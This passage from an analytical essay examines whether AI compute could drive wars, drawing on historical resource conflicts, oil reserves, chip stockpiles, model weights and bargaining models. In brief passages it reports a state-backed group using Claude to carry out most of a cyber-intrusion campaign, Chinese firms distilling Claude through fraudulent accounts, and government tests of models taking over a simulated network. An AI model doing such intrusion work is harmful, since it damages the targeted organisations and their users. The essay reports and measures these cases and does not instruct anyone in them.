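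In the short run, then, the elasticity of demand for compute is probably below 1, so scarcity raises the value of the prize. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, and the data don't cover the chips that companies use for training. Over several years the elasticity could well exceed 1, since businesses need time to find uses for cheaper AI. Demirer and colleagues leave that possibility open.

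### How much of the theory applies to a growing supply

In the resource-war model, the stock can only shrink, whereas the stock of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 and otherwise unchanged demand, that growth would cut the price to 16 percent of its previous level and the total value of compute to 40 percent. Spending on AI chips has risen instead, because buyers want far more compute than they did a year ago. For the total value to hold steady, the amount they would buy at a fixed price has to grow about 1.58-fold a year (the square root of 2.5).

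The incentive for war therefore does not build gradually. An oil field with inelastic demand becomes more tempting over time, but a stock of chips becomes less tempting unless demand keeps growing quickly. A sudden shortage would still increase the temptation. If a blockade stopped Taiwan's fabs, the chips already in data centers and the few advanced fabs elsewhere would become much more valuable, above all to a country with no other source.

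The condition on how much an attacker can capture also applies to compute, and it makes war less likely. An invader would probably get little output from a captured fab, so peace could hold in the model even with very inelastic demand. But country A in the model wants the resource only for its own use and gains nothing by destroying it, so the model covers seizure but not denying the resource to a rival, which is the greater danger for compute. Poor substitutes increase that danger too, since sabotage works best against a rival that can't replace what it has lost.

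The United States, like S in the model, has trouble keeping its promises about exports. It allowed sales of H200s in December 2025 and restricted chip rentals eleven months later, so China has little reason to count on any American offer to keep selling. In the model, A responds to this uncertainty by arming. China has so far responded mainly by paying for domestic chips, an option that A doesn't have.

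### The measurement that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be the change in total spending on compute after a supply cut unrelated to demand. Spending would rise if the elasticity is below 1 and fall if it is above 1.

The American rental rule may provide such a test. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centers that already rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a license. Suppose Chinese companies lost all the machines they rent abroad, which ChinaTalk put at about a fifth of China's compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price of the remaining compute in China would rise by 56 percent and total spending by 25 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the price would rise by 12 percent and spending would fall by 11 percent.

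Researchers would have to compare rental prices for the same chip inside and outside China, to separate the effect of the rule from worldwide changes in demand, and repeat the comparison after two or three years, when Chinese companies have had time to obtain more domestic chips and adapt their software. If the price gap closed while Chinese models kept pace with American ones, that would show that substitutes had worked. Researchers would have to track the models as well as the prices, because the gap could also close if substitutes failed and Chinese companies gave up training leading models.

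## Storability

Substitutes can take years to develop, and a reserve gives a country time to adapt or negotiate. But a reserve is also worth stealing, and once it starts to run down, leaders who think war is likely have a reason to fight while they still have supplies.

### Grain, cassava and the first states

Cereals ripen within a short season and keep for months, so farmers store them, and a tax collector or bandit who finds the granary can take much of a year's food. Farmers can leave cassava in the ground until they want to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that this difference explains where early states formed, because a good harvest could support rulers and officials only if somebody could take it.

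They tested this on more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies, using a five-level scale that runs from no authority above the local community to a large state. Simply comparing societies that grew grain with those that didn't could mislead, because a strong ruler might have made farmers grow it. They therefore estimated from climate how many more calories a hectare of cereals would yield than a hectare of roots or tubers, and used this difference to predict which crop people grew. Relying mainly on cereals raised a society by slightly more than one level, for instance from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Productive land by itself had no clear effect. They also looked at crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492, and found that political hierarchy grew where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over tubers, but not where they only made land more productive.

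A replication by Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), also titled *The Origin of the State*, reproduced the study's main results for the pre-industrial societies. But when they capped the top 3 percent of values for the cereal advantage, the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. They didn't recheck the evidence from the exchange of crops, which doesn't depend on the same data.

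Even if the finding holds, it concerns rulers who tax their own people. Mayshar and colleagues reason that stored grain also makes attacks more profitable, but they offer no evidence on bandits. Their mathematical model still suggests a parallel with compute. In the model, farmers who fear theft plant tubers unless grain yields much more. Renting out computing time is similar to planting tubers, because customers can't hoard the time and thieves can't carry it away.

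### Japan's oil in 1941

A large reserve can discourage other countries from imposing sanctions. After Japan attacked China in 1937, the British government studied whether economic pressure would work. It concluded that sanctions would take one or two years to have an effect even with American help, partly because Japan had large oil reserves (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024, *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*). Britain held back, though it also feared provoking Japan while Germany was rearming.

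The United States then restricted its exports step by step, and on August 1, 1941, it effectively stopped all oil shipments. Japan had about 54 million barrels in storage, 29 million of them for the navy, and was using more than 32 million a year, according to an article on the website of CIMSEC, a maritime-security organization. Without any new supply, the stock would last:

54 ÷ 32 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months

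The historian Bevin Alexander, in *The Descent to Pearl Harbor*, describes a Japanese army study from early 1941 that reached a similar figure, two years of oil and munitions.

Each month of waiting used up about 2.7 million barrels that Japan would need if it fought, so the deadline for an attack came well before the tanks were empty. Suppose the planners wanted a year's supply, 32 million barrels, in hand when the war began:

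(54 − 32) ÷ 2.7 ≈ 8 months

Okazaki and Okubo write that the military pressed for war as the oil reserves declined. Japan attacked in December, four months after the embargo. That autumn Time magazine pointed out that Japan also had to win in China soon, because American aid to China was growing. According to Time, only Japan's high command knew how much oil the country had. The governments enforcing the embargo therefore couldn't tell exactly when Japan would have to choose.

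Italy had no such choice in 1935, when it invaded Ethiopia and the League of Nations left oil out of its sanctions. According to a history of oil in the Second World War published by Marine Corps University, Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. He may have exaggerated, but his remark suggests that the risk of war doesn't simply rise or fall with the size of a country's reserves. A country with almost no oil may have to give in, while one with many years' supply can wait. Japan was in between, with enough oil to start a war but not enough to outlast the embargo.

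Stocks also affect the kind of war a country plans. Germany aimed for quick victories because its stored fuel couldn't support a long war, and by November 1941 its army outside Moscow was short of fuel, trucks and horses.

An enemy can also target a reserve to deny its owner the resource. The American fleet at Pearl Harbor depended on fuel shipped from the mainland and stored in tanks on the island. The Japanese left those tanks intact, but destroying them would have immobilized every ship in the Pacific Fleet, according to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview*.

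### Oil reserves in the 2026 war

The International Energy Agency, a group of 32 countries, was formed in 1974 in response to the 1973 oil crisis. Its members keep emergency oil stocks, and in March 2026 they agreed to release a record 400 million barrels after the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil, or roughly 20 million barrels a day, normally passes through the strait, so the release equaled about 20 days of normal flow.

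The speed of delivery mattered as much as the total. One industry executive estimated that strategic reserves and company stocks together could supply at most 4 to 6 million barrels a day, against a shortage of 5 to 8 million, according to Reuters' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (2026). The IEA's head, Fatih Birol, said the release had calmed the market, but Brent crude had risen by about $10 in the five days since the announcement. He called the stocks a buffer and said only reopening the strait would restore stable supplies.

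By November, the IEA reported that its members had withdrawn 349 million barrels and planned to withdraw about 71 million more by late February 2027. The American reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels in October, its lowest level since 1982, and could drop to 243 million, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerated oil reserve release due to tight diesel market* (2026). Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982* that the United States can withdraw at most about 4.4 million barrels a day, and that the first oil takes 13 days to reach the market after a presidential decision.

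The protection an oil reserve offers depends on its size relative to the country's needs. The Atlantic Council's *The strategic reserve and the Israel-Iran conflict* calculates that nearly 730 million barrels covered about 11.5 weeks of American net crude imports in the early 2010s. In June 2025, 402 million barrels covered 23.8 weeks, because the country produced far more oil itself. At that rate of imports, 243 million barrels would cover about 14 weeks. These figures somewhat overstate the protection, since American refineries need some heavier grades of crude that domestic wells don't supply.

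### Water behind dams and metal in warehouses

Egypt's Aswan High Dam can store about 90 cubic kilometers of usable water, and Egypt's 1959 agreement with Sudan entitles it to take 55.5 from the Nile each year. A full reservoir therefore holds about 19 months' supply, close to how long Japan's oil stocks would have lasted in 1941, and some water would keep arriving whatever Ethiopia did. This reserve may help explain why Egypt tolerated the filling of Ethiopia's dam, which began in 2020. Pakistan can store only about 30 days of river flow, by a widely cited estimate, so it has much less protection if India changes the timing of that flow.

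A reservoir in a desert loses a lot of water. The 1959 agreement allowed for losses of 10 cubic kilometers a year at Aswan, mostly to evaporation, or about 11 percent of the usable volume. An enemy can also destroy a reservoir's dam. After an explosion breached Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in June 2023, most of the reservoir emptied within about a week, and farms in the south lost their irrigation.

Most metals keep for decades, and the amounts are often small enough to store cheaply. Japan aims to hold about 60 days' supply of most rare metals. The United States sold most of its Cold War stockpile after 1990, but in February 2026 it announced a mineral reserve worth about $12 billion. The rare-earth metals and compounds the country imported in 2024 cost about as much as 57 of Nvidia's AI racks. A full year's reserve is therefore affordable, although it would help only manufacturers that can turn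 the metals into magnets.

### Computing time and stored chips

A data center with 100,000 chips permanently loses 2.4 million chip-hours if it stands idle for a day. A company that rents compute abroad therefore has no reserve when its access ends, though it can keep the results of earlier work. Chinese companies that expect to lose foreign rentals at the American license deadline in February 2027 have a reason to finish training their models before then.

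A stored chip keeps working, but it falls behind newer ones. Suppose the performance a buyer gets per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. After five years, the stock does only a fraction of the work that the same money would buy new:

2^(−5 ÷ 2.5) = 1/4

That is a loss of about 24 percent a year, more than twice the rate at which Aswan's water disappears. An old chip also uses more electricity than a new one for the same work, which matters in a data center with limited power.

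Estimates of how long chips stay useful vary widely. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spread the cost of its servers over six years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI hardware was changing quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years would be more realistic, but the Google executive Amin Vahdat said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. Burry was estimating how soon a chip stops being worth its cost, while Vahdat was describing whether it still does useful work, which is what matters to a country that can't buy new chips.

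Prices in China show that a shortage can raise the value of chips by much more than aging lowers it. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If the server had cost 2 million yuan and lost 24 percent, it would have sold for about 1.5 million, a quarter of the asking price. The asking price comes from one unnamed source in an unofficial market, and a decision to admit more chips could lower it quickly. The example with the five-year-old stock assumes that the buyer can get new chips at normal prices, which a cutoff prevents.

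Chips also differ from oil because using them doesn't use them up. A chip used to serve customers today can do military work tomorrow. A government therefore has little reason to stockpile idle chips, except as spares. It can treat every working AI chip in the country as part of its reserve, letting companies use the chips and taking them over in an emergency.

A country cut off from new chips would therefore face a different deadline from Japan's. Its working chips would fail gradually over several years, while its rivals kept adding new ones. In an extreme case, if China received and made no more chips while the rest of the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, China's share of world compute would fall from about 10 percent to 4 percent after one year and below 2 percent after two. A government that expected compute to decide a future conflict could feel the same pressure to act early as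 Japan's leaders did, even though all its machines still worked.

### Model weights

Training turns perishable computing time into a file that lasts. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations on H100s that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the work takes:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 40,000 chip-years

If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the result of all its training takes up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. A thief who copied the file would get the finished model without paying for the training. Unlike the capture of an oil field, the theft would leave the owner with the resource, but the owner couldn't make the model secret again. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

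The thief would still need chips to run the model. The two-terabyte file would fill the memory of 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, though compression could reduce that number. Serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once would take far more chips. IAPS expects that AI agents may eventually turn compute directly into many kinds of intellectual work. In that case, the number of chips would limit how much work the thief could get from the model. The thief also wouldn't have the training data, the failed experiments or the staff who could build the next version, so the stolen model would fall behind as its developer trained new ones.

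A rival can obtain part of the same benefit without stealing the weights, by collecting a strong model's answers and training another model to imitate them. This method is called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by its R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, which has 671 billion weights. Competition mathematics suits distillation because its answers are easy to check, so the result may not carry over to longer and less structured work.

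Imitating a model requires some compute for training and access to the original model, which the owner can try to block. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If those figures are right, blocking access is difficult. But the imitator copies some of the model's abilities and still needs chips to run the copy.

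### Chinese stocks of chips, memory and tools

Chinese companies have repeatedly stocked up when they expected new restrictions. Huawei stockpiled advanced chips in 2019, and the analyst Dylan Patel told the South China Morning Post (*Chinese chips firms stockpile equipment ahead of US-Japan-Netherlands agreement*) that this was why its business took a considerable time to slow after American controls began. In early 2023, while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were negotiating joint limits on chipmaking tools, an unnamed source told the newspaper that one equipment company in Beijing had filled several large warehouses with materials and components. Official figures didn't yet show a rush. China's imports of chipmaking machines were 35 percent lower in December 2022 than a year earlier, because the American rules of that October had already cut off some purchases.

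Tool purchases rose sharply later. China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, even without the extreme ultraviolet machines. Some of these purchases were probably for storage, but Chinese companies were also building many new fabs, and the sales figures don't show how many machines went to each use. Chipmaking machines suit stockpiling because they can work for decades if the owner has spare parts.

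High-bandwidth memory is the part of the compute supply chain that most resembles Japan's oil. China imported it, and chipmakers use it up by building each unit into a finished AI chip. Reuters' *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024) reports that Huawei, Baidu and others bought large amounts from Samsung in 2024 before an expected American ban. The United States imposed the ban that December. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year, and most of the demand was for a type two generations behind the best.

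Almost two years later, no Chinese company could make this memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT's newest version was reportedly in an early production run. Huawei still ships AI chips with memory of its own design but doesn't say who makes it. It might be drawing on its stock, or it might have found a new manufacturer, and how long it can keep shipping these chips depends heavily on which.

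The largest known stock of finished chips is in Hong Kong. A Reuters report carried by CNA cites two unnamed sources who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for Beijing to approve their import. Beijing is still wary of depending on American technology and has let in only small numbers. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong is Chinese territory, so in a crisis Beijing could probably bring the chips to the mainland faster than Washington could get them back. The stock could therefore serve as a reserve even if nobody planned it as one.

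Governments have mostly bought AI chips to use rather than stockpile. South Korea, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would acquire about 50,000 from Nvidia for public computing projects. In a declared crisis, the European Union's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission buy chips on behalf of member states and require some chipmakers to fill priority orders. Priority orders give governments a claim on future production without the cost of storing chips that age, but they work only if the fabs are still running and the government has authority over them.

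### How many months of cutoff the stocks would cover

Because chips aren't used up, their cover is best measured as the time for which a stock could replace new deliveries. Assume China wants its compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The stock then covers:

months = 12 × ln(1 + stored chips ÷ installed chips) ÷ ln(2.5)

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so if the total had not grown since then, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cover about three and a half months. If it had grown at the assumed rate, to about 4.3 million, they would cover less than two months. China's own chip production would lengthen either period.

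Cover for the fabs is harder to estimate, because a production line stops when the first essential input runs out. A company with three years' supply of spare parts and two months' supply of memory can make AI chips for two months. An estimate would need the stock and monthly use of every imported input that Chinese companies can't yet replace. Reuters' sources found it hard even to estimate how much memory the companies had bought. The IEA collects figures on its members' oil stocks, but no international body collects them for chips or the materials that go into them. An outside government considering a cutoff would know about as much as Time did about Japan's oil in 1941, when it knew that stocks were falling but not how much was left.

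## Conversion into military power

Japan's planners counted their barrels of oil in 1941 because warships and aircraft run on it. Wheat and river water also strengthen a country, but turning them into military power takes far more steps. Thomas Homer-Dixon, who proposed the four conditions for a river war, thinks this difference helps explain which resources states fight over.

### Oil, ore and cropland

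*Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (Homer-Dixon, 1994) found little evidence that shortages of renewable resources, such as cropland, forests and fish, cause wars between states. Wars over oil and minerals have been more common, and Homer-Dixon suggests two reasons. First, factories and armies run on oil and coal, and tanks and warships are made of metal, whereas captured cropland and forests produce wealth slowly and less certainly. Second, the countries that depend most on renewable resources tend to be poor, so they are less able to attack a neighbor.

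Homer-Dixon supports this with Arthur Westing's list of twelve twentieth-century conflicts that involved resources, from the First World War to the Falklands War. Ten involved oil or minerals and five involved renewable resources, with three involving both. The two that involved neither oil nor minerals were the "Cod War" of 1972–73 between Britain and Iceland, which had very little violence, and the 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras, which he traces to the migration of landless Salvadoran peasants rather than to an attempt to seize farmland.

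Westing's list, which he called "a selection", is weak evidence. It leaves out resource disputes that stayed peaceful, so it can't show whether a dispute over oil is more likely to turn violent than one over fish. It also can't separate the effect of oil's military usefulness from the effects of its other properties, since oil fields are also concentrated and fixed in place.

Homer-Dixon's own case studies are more informative. His team chose cases that seemed to link scarcity with conflict, which should have made wars over renewable resources easier to find, but they found few signs of such wars between states. The closest case was in Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds. South Africa had negotiated for thirty years to get water from Lesotho's mountains. In 1986 it backed a successful military coup there, and within months the two governments agreed on a huge water project. South Africa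 said it acted because Lesotho sheltered guerrillas of the African National Congress. Homer-Dixon accepts that as a key motive but suspects that water was another. The water was meant for a dry province, not the army, so a state may support the use of force over a resource with little direct military value.

Captured cropland can also help an army quickly if the troops eat the food grown there. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, it planned to feed its troops from Soviet farms and let millions of local people starve.

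### Resources that help their holder take more

A resource can be useful in war without making its holder much better at conquest. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera expects states to compete hardest for cumulative resources, which help their holder protect or acquire other resources. They do so because each gain makes the next one easier and each loss makes further losses more likely.

Germany's takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939 is a clear example of captured resources adding to military power. At Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the border region that contained most of the Czechoslovak fortifications. Less than six months later, Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands almost without a fight and captured hundreds of tanks and Škoda, one of Europe's largest arms makers. When Germany attacked France in 1940, three of its ten armored divisions relied heavily on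 Czech-designed tanks.

Applying Van Evera's test means subtracting what a state loses in taking and holding the resource from what it gains. Kuwait's oil could have paid for many Iraqi weapons, but seizing it led a coalition of more than thirty countries to go to war against Iraq. Van Evera thinks highly cumulative resources are rare and that governments often overestimate how cumulative a resource is. His book uses case studies to test three of its five hypotheses about the causes of war, but not the one about cumulative resources.

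States at war fight to control cumulative resources and also destroy them to keep them from an opponent, according to Van Evera's lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

### Small concessions

If a resource adds to its holder's power, a state that gives some of it up weakens its position in later negotiations. The other side may promise not to ask for more, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is stronger. States might therefore refuse any such concession and fight.

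Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that this needn't happen. In his model, two states share a territory. State 1 holds the fraction *x*, and its chance of winning a war, *p*(*x*), rises with that share. Each year State 1 proposes a new division, and State 2 either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory forever. The whole territory is worth 1 per year. State 2 loses *c* if there is a war, and it values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now.

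State 1 demands just enough to leave State 2 indifferent between fighting and giving in:

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁)) ÷ (1 − δ) − c = (1 − xₜ) + δ × [(1 − p(xₜ)) ÷ (1 − δ) − c]

The left side is the value to State 2 of fighting now. The right side is a year's benefit from the land it keeps, plus the value of fighting next year with worse odds. If the chance of winning equals the share of territory, so that *p*(*x*) = *x*, the yearly demand is:

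xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = c(1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9 and *c* = 1, State 1 gains 1 percent of the territory each year. Starting from an even split, State 2 disappears after 50 years without a war. If the territory had no effect on power, State 1 could demand *c*(1 − δ), or 10 percent, immediately, but would gain nothing after that. State 2 therefore gives up less at first when the territory affects power, but loses more in the end.

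The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning, which is one way to measure cumulativity. The table uses the same values and starts from an even split, with each state equally likely to win.

| Increase in State 1's chance of winning for each extra percentage point of territory | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | State 1's share rises toward 70 percent and stays there |
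| 1 point | State 1 takes everything in 50 years |
| 2 points | State 1 takes everything in about 26 years |

States avoid war in this model because State 1 can make its demands as small as necessary. War becomes possible if the smallest available concession is large, or if a small concession produces a sudden jump in military power. Fearon's example is a river or mountain range that protects whoever holds both sides of it.

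American export licensing has some features of the peaceful case. Washington can approve chip sales in small batches, starting with older models, so no single sale has to change the balance of power much. A government can't transfer a working fab in small parts like this.

### Sudden shifts in power

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for when such bargaining fails. Suppose State 1 is growing stronger and State 2 is becoming relatively weaker. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what each can secure by fighting, and *B* the total value of what they are dividing, now and in the future. State 2 fights if:

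δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much State 1 gains in power over the next year, and the right side is what the two states would save by avoiding war. State 1 would like to keep the peace by promising State 2 a large share in later years. But State 2 knows that State 1 will never settle for less than it could then win by force, which limits how much State 1 can credibly promise.

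For example, suppose the two states are dividing income of 100 a year, that δ is again 0.9, and that war would destroy a fifth of the income. The whole stream is worth 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000. State 2 has a 60 percent chance of winning if it fights now, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 480. The most State 1 can credibly offer is all of this year's income plus whatever it couldn't win by force next year:

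offer = 100 + 0.9 × (1,000 − 800 × State 1's chance of winning next year)

| State 1's chance of winning rises from 40 percent to | Most it can credibly offer | Value to State 2 of fighting now | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 percent | 568 | 480 | Peace is possible |
| 80 percent | 424 | 480 | War |

If State 1's chance instead rose from 40 to 80 percent in steps of 10 points a year, State 1 could offer enough to keep the peace every year. The final balance of power would be the same, but State 2 would never face a loss too large for State 1 to compensate. When states are very patient, war follows if the jump in the chance of winning exceeds *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction that war destroys. In this example, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points.

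Powell describes another route to war, which doesn't require a change in the balance of power. A state may prefer one attack to endless spending on defense. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Keeping up with a rival's compute could put similar pressure on a government, which has to buy more chips every year just to hold its country's share of a fast-growing world total.

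### Bargaining over power itself

If both states can see a dangerous shift in power coming, the rising one could offer to give up some of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that in a basic two-period model, power shifts never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power as well as over the prize. The Cuban missile crisis ended this way. The Soviet missiles would have strengthened Moscow's bargaining position once operational, so the two governments negotiated over the missiles themselves.

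Such deals can fail because of other countries, domestic politics, or what Chadefaux calls problems of fungibility. His basic model assumes that the means of fighting have no other use. A country that gives up a missile loses no income, but one that gives up AI chips also loses the business and research it could have run on them. It is also hard to confirm that a country is using its remaining chips only for civilian work. Armies and companies can use the same kind of chip, which makes chips harder for negotiators to limit than if military AI needed special hardware.

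### From possession to military use

How suddenly a resource shifts the balance of power depends partly on how quickly its new holder can convert it into military power. After Japan captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and neighboring territories in early 1942, they produced about 26 million barrels that year, down from 65 million in 1940. Output recovered to about 50 million in 1943, but American submarines then sank so many tankers that little of the oil reached Japan by the end of the war. Germany captured the Maikop oil fields in the Caucasus in August 1942, but Soviet engineers had wrecked the wells, and the Germans got almost no oil before retreating early the next year.

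Minerals vary more in how easily they convert into military power. Rebels can trade diamonds for rifles within weeks, but uranium ore is useless as an explosive without an enormous industry to process it. In 1940 a Belgian company shipped about 1,200 tonnes of rich ore from the Congo to New York, where it sat in a warehouse until the US Army bought it in 1942. The first atomic bombs followed in 1945, after a project that employed more than 100,000 people.

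River water can become a crude weapon almost immediately. In June 1938 Chinese troops broke the dikes of the Yellow River to slow a Japanese advance, and the flood killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese civilians. But river water does little to help an army attack a distant country, so it scores low on Van Evera's test even where the upstream state can use it as a powerful threat.

Fuel is the easiest of these resources to convert into military power because armies already own the engines that burn it. AI chips are closer to uranium ore because they need other inputs before they have any military use, although a government that can use an existing AI model avoids much of the work.

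### From chips to armed forces

A government that starts with only chips has to install them and train a model, which takes several months for a leading model. It then has to adapt the model to military work, connect it to secret data on secure networks, and build it into the software or weapons that troops use. Finally, soldiers have to learn when to trust the results, and commanders have to change their procedures to use them.

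The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps shows how much these last steps can achieve. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using a system called Maven could match the work of a targeting staff of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had spent several years running exercises and revising the software with its developers. The comparison comes from exercises, in which the staff faced no communications jamming or enemy fire.

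More general models have since entered military use. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Wall Street Journal later reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also reported that they had used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran that began on February 28. These reports do not show how much difference the model made.

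The day before the strikes began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Defense Department six months to phase the products out, which suggests that replacing a model already built into military systems takes time even for the country with the most compute.

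Many intelligence tasks need few chips. Suppose an agency wants a model to read 10 million documents a day, each 1,000 tokens long. If the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ calculations per token and each H100 manages 10¹⁴ a second in practice, the work takes:

10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 230 chips

Additional compute soon adds little military power when it is used to read documents. A country with a million chips could read far more documents, but it might not have that many worth reading, or enough analysts to act on the results.

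### Iran's reason for striking data centers

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said that the Amazon data centers it struck in the Gulf on March 1, 2026, supported enemy intelligence activities. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026) reports the claim but gives no evidence that these sites did military work. Iran also had an interest in presenting civilian buildings as military targets.

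Even so, the claim shows that a government at war was willing to justify such an attack by what the computers might be doing. An attacker can photograph tanks refueling at a depot, but a server that handles bank payments looks the same from outside as one that sorts satellite images. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told The News International that data centers would very likely become frequent targets as armies relied more on digital systems. According to the article, data centers get less protection than oil refineries and desalination plants. If governments start defending them with missiles, they may protect the machines but also convince an opponent that the machines are important to the military.

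### Attacks that run on computing time

Cyberattacks take fewer steps to turn chips into military effect, because the software can act on a target directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work. China denied involvement. If Anthropic's account is right, the attackers used compute for espionage without owning the chips, by using an American company's service until it banned their accounts.

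The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how such attacks improve with more compute. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over completely. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59 percent, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. Newer models also got further on the same budget, with the average rising from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

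These results are the best direct evidence that compute itself can produce an attacking capability, because the testers needed no extra skill to get the improvement. But unlike real military networks, the simulated network had no defenders watching for an attack. Breaking into a network also doesn't guarantee victory in a war. An hour before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's military used. Ukraine soon found other ways to communicate, and the invasion failed to take Kyiv.

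Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. A cyber capability is therefore more cumulative if it favors attackers, or if one country has it well before others. It could also help its holder steal model weights and chip designs. Compute would then be cumulative in Van Evera's sense, because it would help a country acquire more AI capability.

### Whether organization or compute sets the pace

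Skeptics of compute's military value argue that armed forces adopt technology slowly, however many chips their country has. In May 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, and many had thicker armor. But most French tanks lacked radios, and the army spread many of them among its infantry. Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions that could move and communicate together, so it got more from captured Czech designs than France got from much of its own production.

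If the skeptics are right, AI will shift military power gradually, as units learn to use it and rivals copy what works. That resembles the version of Powell's example in which power shifts in steps of 10 points a year and the states can always find a peaceful bargain. A country behind in compute would also have time to narrow the gap by training its soldiers better.

The counterargument is that AI could speed up AI research, so a lead might grow before the armed forces adopt the technology. Oil can help an army capture more oil, but compute can help produce better algorithms, better chip designs and better use of existing chips without any conquest. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI models to write and test programs, had recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources by scheduling work better, and had cut the training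 time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent.

Small improvements like these can add up or fade away, depending on how much each one contributes to the next. Suppose a country starts with a 10 percent lead in AI capability, and each percentage point it gains in one year adds *k* points the following year. By the fifth year its lead is:

10 × (1 + k + k² + k³ + k⁴) percent

With *k* = 0.5, the lead is about 19 percent and never exceeds 20 percent. With *k* = 1 it is 50 percent, and with *k* = 1.5 it is 132 percent and growing faster each year. AlphaEvolve's results don't show what *k* is, because they are savings from separate projects and don't measure how one year's progress affects the next. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of how well research labor can replace compute are consistent with either a large or a small *k*.

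Compute would be more cumulative than oil if *k* stayed above 1 for several years and the results quickly became usable in war. That is roughly the fear behind *Superintelligence Strategy*. A high *k* alone isn't enough, because a much better model would still need sensors, weapons and trained users for most military tasks. Cyberattacks are the main exception, so they are the most likely way for a sudden lead in AI to quickly shift the balance of power.

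Military exercises could measure how much organization matters. One group of units would get ten times its current computing time with no extra training, while another would keep its current computing time and get six months of extra training with the model. If the extra training improved results more, that would support the skeptics' account for ordinary military work. AISI's tests already count against that account for cyberattacks, but nobody has published a comparable test against a well-staffed military network.

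To estimate *k*, an AI developer could give some research teams much more computing time for AI research assistants while keeping their staff and experiment budget constant. The developer would mainly need to find out whether the improved models then sped up the next round of research by at least as much. A single faster round would show only that AI is useful in research, so the test would have to continue through several generations of models. A rival government would also need to learn the results before they could reassure it.
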